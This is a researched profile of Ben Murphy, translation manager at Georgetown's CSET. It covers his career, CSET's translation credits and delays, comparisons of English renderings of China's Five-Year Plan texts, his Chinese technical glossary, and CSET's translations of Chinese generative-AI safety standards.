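# Ben Murphy, translation manager at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology: career and work

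## Murphy's training, earlier career and role at CSET

Ben Murphy is Translation Manager at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET publishes English translations of foreign documents on artificial intelligence (AI) and other technology, and Murphy edits them. Most of the originals are Chinese documents such as national plans, regulations, technical standards, and notices about funding and recruitment. Murphy came to CSET after 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

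CSET was founded in 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers testify before Congress and brief congressional staff and national security agencies. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and became its interim executive director in 2025, calls it the first Washington think tank to work entirely on security and emerging technology in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). She also writes that CSET built its staff from the beginning around skills in data work, foreign languages, national security and technical subjects. Murphy's background covers two of these, foreign languages and national security.

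Toner's report covers seven research teams and has no separate entry for translation. CSET lists Murphy's staff page under "Data Science". Translation therefore appears to serve the research teams as well as outside readers, though this is an inference from how CSET arranges its pages.

### Education and government career

Nearly everything public about Murphy's career before 2019 comes from CSET's staff page, *Ben Murphy*. He earned a B.A. in history at Reed College and an M.A. in East Asian studies at Harvard University. He also studied at National Taiwan University in Taipei and Fujian Normal University on the Chinese mainland, and he is fluent in Mandarin. CSET does not give dates for his studies or name the subjects he studied in Taiwan and Fujian. Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters, while the mainland uses simplified ones.

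Neither of his degrees is in a technical field, but the documents he now edits deal with semiconductors, training data and machine learning. One way he has addressed this is by creating and maintaining a public glossary of Chinese technical terms.

According to CSET, Murphy worked at the CIA as a project manager, instructor, translation manager, linguist, analyst and editor. The order of these roles and the subjects he covered are unknown. Two of the roles, translation manager and editor, match his work at CSET.

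Murphy belongs to the American Translators Association. Its Chinese-language division includes his glossary among the reference works it recommends to members, alongside terminology databases from the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund.

### Who translates and who edits

The credits at the start of CSET's translations are the best evidence of what Murphy's job involves. Nine translations from October 2019 to May 2026 list an outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, Inc., as translator and Murphy as editor.

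Three of the nine documents are Russian. The earliest, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), is the national AI strategy that Vladimir Putin approved by decree. *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation, 2019) is a later notice on carrying out that strategy. *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, 2021) surveys the country's AI industry.

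Two more documents concern China's Five-Year Plans, which set national economic and social priorities. The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (2020) set out the Party's priorities for the 14th plan, and Xinhua's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021) is the full plan as the state news agency published it.

The remaining four are Chinese standards for generative AI. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The other three come from the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). Their titles all begin with *Cybersecurity Technology*. They are a draft on AI services (2024), a draft on training data (2024) and the final standard on services (2025).

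| Document | Original published | Date of CSET translation | Murphy's title in the credits | CSET file number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President of the Russian Federation, AI strategy | 10 October 2019 | 28 October 2019 | Translation Lead | none in file name |
| Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, priorities for the 14th plan | 3 November 2020 | 1 December 2020 | Translation Lead | t0237 |
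| Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation, notice | 4 December 2019 | 31 March 2021 | Translation Lead | t0267 |
| Xinhua, 14th plan | 12 March 2021 | 12 May 2021 | Translation Lead | t0284 |
| NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence, industry survey | April 2021 | 6 December 2021 | Translation Manager | t0395 |
| TC260, safety requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | Translation Manager | t0588 |
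| SAMR and SAC, draft on services | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Translation Manager | t0603 |
| SAMR and SAC, draft on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | Translation Manager | t0616 |
| SAMR and SAC, final standard on services | 30 June 2025 (online) | 28 May 2026 | Translation Manager | t0661 |

Only the Russian ministry's notice has a second editor, Ryan Fedasiuk, then a CSET research analyst, whose name comes before Murphy's. Murphy is the sole editor of the other two Russian documents. CSET mentions only one foreign language, Mandarin, on his staff page, so it is unclear how he checks a translation from Russian against the original.

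CSET's publications list, *Reports*, refers to translations "produced by CSET's in-house translation team", but according to these credits an outside firm did the translating in all nine cases. The in-house team seems to choose documents, edit the English, introduce each text and run the catalogue. Its size is unclear, since Murphy's is the only name that recurs in the credits.

Translation speed varied widely across these nine documents, which are a small, non-random sample. CSET had the Russian strategy in English 18 days after its publication, the Party's priorities after four weeks, and the draft on training data after 19 months. The fastest translations were mostly of documents of obvious national importance, but the TC260 requirements, a technical text, took only five weeks.

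### Start date and job title

CSET does not state when Murphy joined. His credit on the translation of the Russian strategy suggests that he was in post by late October 2019, within the organisation's first year. The translation's date comes from a later CSET list, and CSET could have added the credit afterwards, but there is no sign that it did. The earliest work on his staff page is consistent with this date. It summarises how Chinese media reacted to three American policy moves and statements on AI in the autumn of 2019, one of which concerned the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

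Murphy's title changed from Translation Lead to Translation Manager between 12 May and 6 December 2021. It is hard to tell whether this was a promotion or only a new name for the same post, because the division of work in the credits did not change. The older title still heads his *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which has entries from as late as March 2026, probably because nobody has updated the heading.

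### What the editing adds

The translation of Russia's 2019 strategy has a plain front page with a short introduction, a link to the original, the credits and a note that the parentheses are from the Russian text, not the translator. By the end of 2020, CSET was using a fuller layout that gives a summary, the title in both languages, the source and date of the original and a link to it. CSET often includes a link to an archived copy as well, in case the issuing body takes down the original. When the text mentions sums of money, CSET tends to add an exchange rate for the day of the translation.

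The translations keep the original wording of difficult terms in brackets after the English, so that readers who know the language can check the choice. Footnotes headed "Translator's note" give longer explanations. In the English version of TC260's requirements, one such note explains that the committee's English name comes from its website's masthead and gives another Chinese name that the committee apparently also uses or used to use. Another records that one of the companies that drafted the standard changed its name in December 2023. Without that note, a researcher looking for the company under its old name might miss its later activity.

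The notes are unsigned, and it is unclear from the heading whether the firm or the editor wrote them. Some almost certainly came from someone familiar with CSET's earlier publications. One note in the TC260 requirements refers to CSET's translation of an earlier draft from autumn 2023, and another in the Russian Ministry of Economic Development document links to the 2019 strategy. It seems reasonable to credit such notes to CSET, but crediting any single one to Murphy would be a guess.

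### Requests, feedback and Translation Snapshots

Anyone can browse the catalogue on CSET's website and use a request form to ask for documents that are not in it. The numbers of requests CSET receives and accepts are not public. Murphy is the named contact for comments on the translations, so he answers for them to outside readers as well as to colleagues.

CSET also groups its translations by theme in short posts called Translation Snapshots, which each summarise a handful of documents and link to the full texts. Murphy's staff page links to six of them among his related work. The one on Russian AI policy, CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022), appeared under his byline on 13 December 2022. It covers four documents: the 2019 strategy, draft resolutions that assign about $217 million to AI development from 2021 to 2023, the ministry's notice, and the industry survey, which describes Russia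 as falling behind and recommends raising research funding three- to five-fold. CSET had published all four separately over a little more than two years. Together, they let a reader without Russian compare the government's ambitions with the funding for them and with a pessimistic view from inside the country.

A later Snapshot, CSET (2023), does the same for Chinese programmes to recruit scientists and engineers from abroad. It collects nine documents that Chinese institutions issued between 2011 and 2020, including application guides, a scholarship scheme for students overseas, a list of vacancies at a research institute in Hefei and the rules for work permits. Six of the nine translations date from five weeks in June and July 2020, so CSET appears to have translated them as a batch. It returned to the subject three years later, reasoning that programmes from before COVID-19 might serve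 as a model for China's recruitment after the pandemic.

Murphy was still the contact for feedback in CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on Chinese standards for generative AI, which includes a translation from November 2025.

### Scope and size of the catalogue

CSET's translations have mostly covered Chinese technology policy from the start. The early translations that CSET lists include China's science and technology plan for 2016–2020, notices about recruiting foreign experts, and guidelines for cities that wanted to become AI "pilot zones". China's science ministry planned 20 of these zones by 2023. When the ministry announced a group of AI experts, CSET translated the list of members and added what it could find about each in public sources.

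CSET was still adding translations to its publications list, *Reports*, in summer 2026. That summer's additions include a plan for AI in education, a plan for the electronics industry, a draft policy on datasets for training AI models and a list of 67 technologies that the Chinese government wants to bring to market. Russian documents are a small part of the translations. The four in Murphy's Snapshot were those CSET considered most noteworthy at the end of 2022.

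The total number of translations is unclear because CSET's publications list does not give one. The file numbers run from t0237 in December 2020 to t0661 in May 2026, which would suggest more than 600 translations if every number stood for a published document. But CSET may number translations that it never publishes. The numbering is also incomplete, since the file name of the 2019 Russian strategy has no number.

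The file numbers may be more useful as a rough guide to pace. They rose by 158 in the year to December 2021 and by 193 over the following 28 months. They rose by only 28 between April 2024 and November 2025, and then by 45 in less than seven months. If CSET numbers its translations in order, output fell steeply after early 2024 and has since partly recovered. But CSET might assign a number when it commissions a translation rather than when it publishes one, in which case the dates of the slowdown would shift.

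## How difficult Chinese terms are translated: the 2025 Party Proposal and the technical glossary

The Communist Party's Central Committee begins the public work on a Five-Year Plan with a Proposal that lists its priorities. China's legislature adopts the longer Outline months later. The Central Committee adopted the Proposal for the 15th plan, which covers 2026–2030, at its Fourth Plenum on 23 October 2025. Five days later, Xinhua released an official English version, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025).

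CSET made its own translation of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party's Proposal, although Xinhua had already published one in English. According to the first footnote, "CSET's translation manager" thinks Xinhua's version "glosses over much of the nuance" of the Chinese. The footnote does not name Murphy, but he holds that title, so this is one of the few published judgements on translation that can be traced to him. CSET's introduction refers to the legislature's March 2026 session as still to come, so the translation dates from roughly the four months before it.

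### The Chinese text and two English versions

The first three of the Proposal's 61 articles, which review the previous five years and describe China's situation, are enough for a rough test of Murphy's opinion.

The third article of the Chinese text (CPC Central Committee, 2025) opens with 大国关系牵动国际形势. Xinhua translates this as "Relations between major countries have an important bearing on the international landscape", and CSET as "Relationships between great powers drive the international situation". The verb 牵动 describes one thing moving another, and "drive" keeps more of that meaning than "have an important bearing on". The translation of 大国, literally "big country", matters more, because "major countries" could be any large states, while "great powers" suggests states that compete for influence over others.

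The next part of the sentence is about how the international situation affects 国内发展, "domestic development". Xinhua translates this as "the domestic development of every country". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "of every country", and the next clause is about China's own development, so the phrase seems more likely to refer to China alone. CSET translates it as "domestic development".

Murphy's complaint is strongest where the Party uses a set phrase. Later in the same article, the drafters admit to blockages in 国内大循环, which CSET translates as "domestic great circulation". The phrase refers to half of an economic policy that Xi Jinping introduced in 2020, in which domestic consumption is meant to lead the economy and foreign trade to support it. Xinhua writes only that obstacles "are impeding economic flows", so a reader cannot tell that the passage concerns a named policy or that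 the blockages are domestic. Two articles later, the CPC Central Committee's English version translates the same Chinese phrase as "the domestic economy".

Xinhua also softens the Party's language about itself. In the first article, the Party claims to have gained in 战斗力, a military word that CSET translates as "fighting strength" and Xinhua translates as "ability".

Xinhua's translation is sometimes better than CSET's. For 大国博弈, CSET writes "the game being played between the great powers" and Xinhua writes "major-country rivalry". CSET's version is more literal, since 博弈 is the word for "game" in "game theory", but "rivalry" is blunter and probably closer to what the drafters meant. CSET's wording is also sharper than the Chinese in places. It translates 优势 as "superiority" for China's socialist system and as "advantages" for the country's market, industry and workforce, although the original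 uses the same word for all of them in a single sentence.

On this evidence Murphy's opinion is fair as regards slogans and political vocabulary. Much of the rest differs only in style.

### Brackets, notes and archived texts

In these three articles, CSET gives the original Chinese in brackets after 12 phrases and attaches five translator's notes to the title and text. Xinhua's version has no notes on the same passages, but a note a little later explains two numbered slogans. Work by other researchers also supports the case for such notes. In *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024) call the vocabulary of Chinese industrial policy "vague and often misleading" and devote a whole briefing to seven terms.

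In its note on 大国, CSET explains that the translator uses "great power" when they judge that the word has its general geopolitical sense, and "power" when it refers to a country's strength in one field, as in "S&T power" (S&T is science and technology). Readers can tell from the note that the translator chose between the two case by case.

The rule has a weakness, because CSET also uses "power" for a different Chinese word, 强国, or "strong country". In another note, CSET translates the Party's goal for 2049 as a "modernized socialist world power", where the Chinese has 强国 and no word for "world". Xinhua's phrase for the same goal is "a great modern socialist country". A reader of CSET's English therefore cannot know which Chinese word "power" translates unless the original is given in brackets, as it is in the note on the 2049 goal.

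CSET's most awkward phrase is "new and old dynamic conversion", for 新旧动能转换. According to its note, this means upgrading old industries or replacing them with technologically advanced ones. Xinhua's "transitioning to new growth drivers" conveys most of that meaning without a note. CSET's version keeps the word "old", and with it the point that some existing industries are to be replaced. But few readers would understand it without the note, and the word order could suggest that new things are turning into old ones. CSET is also not fully consistent, since it translates 动能 as "momentum" a few lines earlier, in a remark on world growth.

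Literal translation also produces long sentences. The first article lists the achievements of the past five years in a single Chinese sentence, which CSET keeps as one sentence joined by semicolons and Xinhua divides into 13. Xinhua's version is quicker to read for someone who wants to know what the Party thinks of its record. CSET's version suits an analyst who tracks particular phrases from one document to the next and would lose track of them in smoother English.

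CSET links to archived copies of both the Chinese source and Xinhua's English translation, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Readers can also use the archived Chinese to catch CSET's own mistakes. CSET's introduction twice attributes the Proposal to the "Fifth Plenum", while the translation below it correctly has "Fourth". The Party Central Committee's previous Proposal, in 2020, came from a Fifth Plenum, so CSET may have reused an old introduction. In CSET's translation of that 2020 Proposal, the English title mistakenly refers to objectives for 2030, while the Chinese title printed beneath it has 2035.

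### The glossary

Murphy maintains the CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary, a public spreadsheet, to keep translations consistent across hundreds of documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's platform for data tools, opened in 2022. It supports the glossary but does not list it among the tools or datasets on its home page.

CSET launched the glossary in December 2024, when Murphy counted more than 16,000 terms. The sheet has no running total, so finding the current number requires downloading it and counting the rows. Work began well before the launch, since many entries are dated 2021 or 2022. Several unrelated entries, including Alzheimer's disease and a Chinese satellite, are dated 6 July 2021, which may be when Murphy started recording dates.

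The spreadsheet has five columns: the Chinese term, the English translation, translator's notes, the pronunciation in pinyin (the standard romanisation, with numbers for the tones) and the date of the last change. The second column also includes alternative translations and abbreviations. Anyone may copy and adapt the glossary for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source, under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0).

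The simplest entries give only the accepted English term. Murphy translates AI对齐 as "AI alignment", the usual English name for the work of making AI systems act as people intend. 对齐 is an everyday word for lining things up, so a translator new to the subject might well write "AI calibration" or "AI matching". The entry dates from July 2022 and has no explanatory note.

Product names are harder to translate because they may have no accepted English version. Murphy translates 360智脑, an AI product of the internet company Qihoo 360, as "360 Smart Brain" and marks this as tentative. He notes that the product's website gives no English name, but that the *South China Morning Post* and others use "Smart Brain". For the same company's 360奇元, he keeps the Chinese sound, "360 Qiyuan". The two choices may seem inconsistent, but because both names are in the glossary, CSET's translations can treat each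 the same way every time.

A literal translation can also refer to the wrong thing, or to nothing an English reader would recognise. The Chinese name for one Soviet anti-aircraft missile includes the word for "gecko", after NATO's name for it. Murphy translates it using the Russian name, "9K33 Osa", and notes that *osa* means "wasp" and that the NATO name is "Gecko". With the Chinese, Russian and NATO names in one row, a researcher can match a Chinese article to Western or Russian sources on the same weapon.

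Article 42 of the Proposal calls for better results from 爱国卫生运动, a term that also has an entry in the glossary. Murphy translates it as "patriotic health campaigns" and explains that it refers to a series of public health and fitness drives that go back to 1952. Without that explanation, a foreign reader might take the phrase for a new slogan. Murphy last changed the entry on 3 February 2026.

The glossary's entries vary in quality. For example, Murphy's entire note on a housing and health project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is "CAS thing." Alan Turing has two entries because Chinese writers spell his first name in two ways, so translators can find him under either spelling.

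The glossary matters more because an outside firm drafts many of the translations and CSET edits them. If both use the same list, a term should be translated the same way whoever handles the document. It is unclear whether the firm works from the glossary, and CSET's wording does change over the years. In a 2020 note on the earlier Proposal by the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, CSET translated the Party's goal for 2021 as "form a well-off society in an all-round way". By 2025 this had become "to comprehensively establish a moderately prosperous society". The newer English is better, but a search for it would miss the older document. A search for the Chinese phrase, which CSET prints in both notes, finds both.

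### English versions of the full plan

China's 14th Five-Year Plan appeared in March 2021, and the draft ran to 142 pages. The Chinese journalist behind the newsletter Pekingnology wrote in *Part II of select translations of 14th FYP (2021-2025)* that no English version existed and that a "one-man shop" could not translate the whole text. CSET published its full translation on 12 May 2021. The official English book, Central Compilation & Translation Press' *The Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan for Economic and Social Development* (2021), followed in September.

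CSET's introduction to the 2021 translation, on its page for Xinhua's text, also explains the word "Outline," which readers could mistake for a summary. The Chinese government had used the same word for the longest and most authoritative versions of earlier plans. CSET later used the translation as the starting point for a collection on the sector plans that followed.

*A Kínai Népköztársaság 15. ötéves terve* (Salát 2026), a Hungarian analysis of the new plan, still cites CSET's translation for the 14th plan but cites Xinhua's English for the 2025 Proposal. This is weak evidence from one scholar, but it is consistent with when the translations appeared. CSET's version of the 14th plan came out months before the official book, whereas Xinhua's English version of the 2025 Proposal was available within a week.

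China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). CSET does not appear to have translated the plan's Outline, but at least two other organisations have. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, published a bilingual edition, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, and credits the translation and layout to Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic. EUCLERA, an EU-funded project on Chinese legal reform, published *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

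Much of the Outline's opening repeats the Proposal word for word in Chinese, so readers can compare how all four English versions translate the same terms.

| Chinese | Xinhua (Proposal) | CSET (Proposal) | Claude (Outline) | EU project (Outline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 大国关系 | relations between major countries | relationships between great powers | great power relations | relations between major countries |
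| 大国外交 | major-country diplomacy | great power diplomacy | major-country diplomacy | major-country diplomacy |
| 国内大循环 (in the passage on blockages) | economic flows | domestic great circulation | the domestic circulation | the domestic circulation |
| 新旧动能转换 | transitioning to new growth drivers | new and old dynamic conversion | new-and-old kinetic energy transition | transitioning to new growth drivers |
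| 战斗力 (of the Party) | ability | fighting strength | fighting capability | ability |

The EU project follows Xinhua closely, often for whole sentences, so its agreement is not independent support for Xinhua's choices. It departs from the official wording in places, usually for the better. For example, it replaces Xinhua's "every country" with "our domestic development". EUCLERA also converts China's grain harvest from the traditional *jin* into tons and explains slogans that foreign readers would not otherwise understand.

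It translates 关键核心技术 less consistently, using "key core technologies" in a chapter title and "critical core technologies" in the text. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* explains that Chinese leaders use the term mostly for technologies that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. Readers may not realise that both English phrases carry this meaning.

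Claude's version is mostly readable and keeps some of the flavour that Xinhua removes, but it has trouble with particular terms. It translates 大国 as "great power" in one paragraph and "major-country" in another, without explanation. It also uses "great-power politics" for 强权政治, the ordinary phrase for "power politics". Its "kinetic energy transition" is literal, like CSET's phrase, but has no note, even though the plan also covers actual energy at length. It doesn't explain the "two establishments", a slogan about Xi's position and ideas.

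Claude's translation in the Sinocism edition has two errors of meaning. The first is in an instruction to officials to follow the Party's 20th National Congress and the later meetings of the Central Committee which that congress elected. Claude translates this as "the 20th and successive Central Committees", which is a different set of bodies. The second is in a line at the front of the document, which states in Chinese that the text to rely on is the one the legislature finally approves and Xinhua publishes. Claude's version, "This report shall be based on the text finally reviewed and approved", gives English readers little sign that the document may be a draft. The edition prints the Chinese alongside both passages, but only people who read Chinese can use it to find the errors.

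Inconsistent terms are especially troublesome for people who compare the Proposal with the Outline to see what changed, as FPRI (2026), a report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, does. Someone who read the Proposal in CSET's English and the Outline in Claude's would see "dynamic conversion" become "kinetic energy transition" and might suspect a new policy, although the Chinese is identical. There are real changes near this phrase. The Outline's opening adds a complaint that supply is strong and demand weak, and it warns of risks from real estate, local government debt and smaller financial institutions, which the Proposal doesn't mention until article 50.

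A small newsletter can now publish the whole plan in English, which Pekingnology could not do in 2021. CSET can therefore add less by being the first to translate a long document, and more by explaining what a slogan refers to, when a phrase is older than it looks, and where the translator had to choose between renderings. AI may take over some of that explaining too. Nothing in the Sinocism edition suggests that anyone gave Claude a list of terms or asked it for notes, and either might have prevented several of these faults. Someone would still have to check the notes, because a confident explanation of the wrong institution would mislead readers more than no explanation would.

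Murphy does not appear to have commented publicly on machine translation, and it is unclear whether the firm that CSET uses starts from machine output. His glossary would suit machine translation, though. QuantEcon's *Translation Glossary* describes how an economics education project includes a fixed list of terms in every translation request it sends to Claude, so that the model uses the project's wording. QuantEcon's list for simplified Chinese had 357 terms in October 2025. Murphy's had about 45 times as many when it launched, and its licence would let a non-commercial translator use it in the same way, though the tentative entries would need checking first.

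## Translations of Chinese AI rules and safety standards

China regulates generative AI partly through detailed standards for how companies should test their models. In a Translation Snapshot current to 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) groups five related translations: a technical document from February 2024, three draft national standards, and guidelines on how China should write AI standards in general. Murphy is credited as editor of at least four of them.

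### What the February 2024 document requires

Companies that register a public generative AI service with the Chinese authorities submit a safety assessment. In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out what the assessment must cover. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

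Before collecting training data, a company must sample each source, and it may not collect from any source where more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then repeats the check on the data it has collected. For the assessment, assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be free of all 31 risks. They also use keyword lists and classifiers to check at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must pass.

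To test outputs, the company writes at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The company also checks that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political.

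Two clauses cover issues other than content. One requires companies to assess the supply chain for their chips, software and computing power, especially whether supplies will continue. The other requires them to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and AI that people could use to create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attaches no test or threshold to the second clause.

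### From technical document to national standard

The February 2024 document was the final version of a draft that TC260 had published the previous October. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. SAMR and SAC, the market regulator and the standards administration, published a draft of the standard in May 2024 and the final version on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. CSET has translated all four texts, and its translation of the final standard is dated 28 May 2026.

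The list of 31 risks barely changed along the way, but other provisions did.

| Provision | Technical document, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | Final national standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain assessment | Required | Required | Absent |
| Attention to long-term risks | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Models from third parties must be registered | Required | Absent | Absent |
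| 90% pass mark for outputs | Required | In a reference appendix only | Required |
| Regular inspection of models for backdoors | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Rules for models that run on users' devices | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Illegal prompts before action against a user | Three in a row or five in a day | Number not specified | Number not specified |

The final version from SAMR and SAC also has 25 pages of assessment methods. For example, the 2024 document already required companies to have consent to train on personal information. The final standard adds a way to check this, by drawing at least 4,000 items from the training data and looking for personal information used without consent. In its introduction to the final text, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

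CSET's introduction to the February 2024 document describes the supply chain assessment as a notable addition to the earlier draft, and the Snapshot repeats this. CSET's introduction to the final standard does not mention that the assessment was removed, so someone who read only the introductions would probably assume that the standard still requires it.

### Drafts that readers could mistake for current rules

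CSET puts "Draft for Feedback" in the titles of drafts and updates some older pages. Its page for the October 2023 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* now has a note directing readers to the final version. Timing is more often the problem, because the final Chinese text can appear soon after the English translation of the draft, or even before it.

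CSET published its translation of the draft guidelines on AI standards, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), on 12 June 2024. The final guidelines are dated 5 June 2024 and went online on 2 July, according to CSET's 2025 translation of them. The draft translation was therefore out of date within three weeks, and CSET did not publish a translation of the final version for another 15 months.

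CSET's more recent *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates a draft of AI ethics rules from August 2025. Under the draft, organisations that develop AI would set up ethics committees or pay an outside centre to review their projects. A committee would normally decide within 30 days and check approved projects at least once a year. Projects on a special list would also need a second review by outside experts. The authorities could waive this second review for services that already have to register, such as generative AI, if registration covers ethics.

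CSET published this translation of the draft on 12 May 2026, 39 days after China had released the final trial version. CSET notes this in the introduction and says it is translating the final text, but that translation was not on its publications list that summer. The two versions differ in at least two details. Eleven bodies issued the draft, while ten issued the final version, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The title also seems to have changed, since Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has "Ethical Review and Services" where CSET's translation of the draft has "Ethics Management Services". The draft is therefore not a reliable guide to the rules now in force.

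China finalised its standards on data labelling and training data in April 2025, but by that December CSET had not found a public copy of either. CSET calls such delays by the standards body a step backward in transparency. Translations of the two drafts were therefore still useful in late 2025, although the final texts may differ from the drafts, as happened with the standard on AI services.

### How long the translations took

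CSET translated the February 2024 document in 35 days, counting from the date printed on it. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* says it was officially released on 4 March, which would make it 31 days. CSET took 202 days to translate the May 2024 draft, although it is about as long as the February document and shares much of its wording. It took more than a year and a half to translate each of the two April 2024 drafts on data.

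The translations that CSET added in 2026 vary just as much in how long they took. CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) took 94 days. Five government bodies issued the plan, which aims to build AI education for every level of schooling and for adults, according to China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026). CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* (2026), an older notice on AI teaching in primary and secondary schools, took 603 days and came out in English two weeks after the newer plan.

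Murphy still translates as well as edits, and he translated the fastest items himself. On 3 December 2024, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, one day after new American controls on chip exports to China. CSET's translation of the ban, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), has the same date, and CSET credits Murphy as both translator and editor. He is also credited with both roles on CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which came out two days after Xinhua's report of a session on AI for the Party's top leaders. A third example is CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), on internet governance, which took 13 days.

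| Document | Status | Public in Chinese | CSET translation | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on the United States | Final | 3 December 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 0 |
| Politburo session on AI | News report | 26 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 2 |
| Politburo session on internet governance | News report | 29 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 13 |
| Generative AI technical document, first version | Draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 28 |
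| Generative AI technical document | Final | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 |
| "AI + Education" plan | Final | 10 April 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 94 |
| Guidelines on AI standards | Draft | 18 January 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 146 |
| Standard on generative AI services | Draft | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 |
| AI ethics review measures | Draft | 7 August 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 278 |
| Standard on generative AI services | Final | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 332 |
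| Guidelines on AI standards | Final | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 |
| Standard on data labelling | Draft | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 |
| Standard on training data | Draft | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 |
| Notice on AI in schools | Final | 2 December 2024 | 28 July 2026 | 603 |

CSET does not explain the long delays, but its file numbers give some idea of when they occurred. Murphy's own translations came out so fast that CSET must have numbered them within days of the Chinese texts: t0604 on 3 December 2024, t0643 in late April 2025 and t0665 by 12 December 2025. If CSET assigns numbers in order, the draft on training data, t0616, got its number between the first two dates. In that case, it waited at least eight months for a number and at least six more for publication. The final standard on services fits this pattern, since its number, t0661, is lower than t0665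 and the December 2025 Snapshot describes its translation as under way.

CSET's output probably declined more gradually than the file numbers seemed to show, with no clear recovery. The numbers rose by 55 in the year to April 2025 and by about 33 in the year or so after that. The apparent steep fall between April 2024 and November 2025 came largely from the late publication of t0616.

### Who has used them

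Researchers outside CSET have relied on these translations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a paper on Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, recommends TC260 as a partner on standards and cites CSET's English version of the February 2024 document. A footnote warns that CSET's title differs slightly from the official English one, which has "security" where CSET has "safety". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either. CSET explains in a translator's note that the drafters were mostly concerned with preventing accidents, not deliberate abuse. CSET's choice of "safety" is reasonable, but people who search for the official title could miss its translation.

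The paper also shows how easily readers can confuse versions. It says "an initial draft" of the document covered long-term risks and the first draft of the national standard did not. A reader could conclude that TC260 had removed the subject by February 2024, but the clause is still in the version the paper cites. The paper adds that TC260 published a separate framework in September 2024 covering biological weapons and loss of human control, so the committee had not abandoned the topic.

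Murphy's Politburo translation was taken up sooner. The following week, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, in which specialists discussed Xinhua's report and the editor pointed readers to Murphy's translation. The specialists disagreed about how much was new. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the message as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, while CSET's Helen Toner was struck by how little it had changed.

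The editor also noted where other translators would differ from CSET. Murphy translates 自主可控 as "autonomously controllable", while DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous" for the first half because the term refers to avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers. DigiChina's wording is clearer, since "autonomously controllable" in a text about AI could suggest a system that controls itself.

AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* is a plain-text copy of CSET's translation. It carries a warning that translators' notes may be missing, so readers may not see why CSET chose the word "safety".

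### Selection and framing

*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study in the translation journal *Babel*, examines Interpret: China, an archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, by comparing 335 Chinese texts with their English translations. It finds that the archive's picture of China depends less on systematic differences in wording than on which texts it includes and how it presents them. The study argues that even accurate translations can contribute to a slanted picture if the translator's organisation picks unrepresentative documents or introduces them in a one-sided way. The recurring themes are geopolitical and security competition, and economic development.

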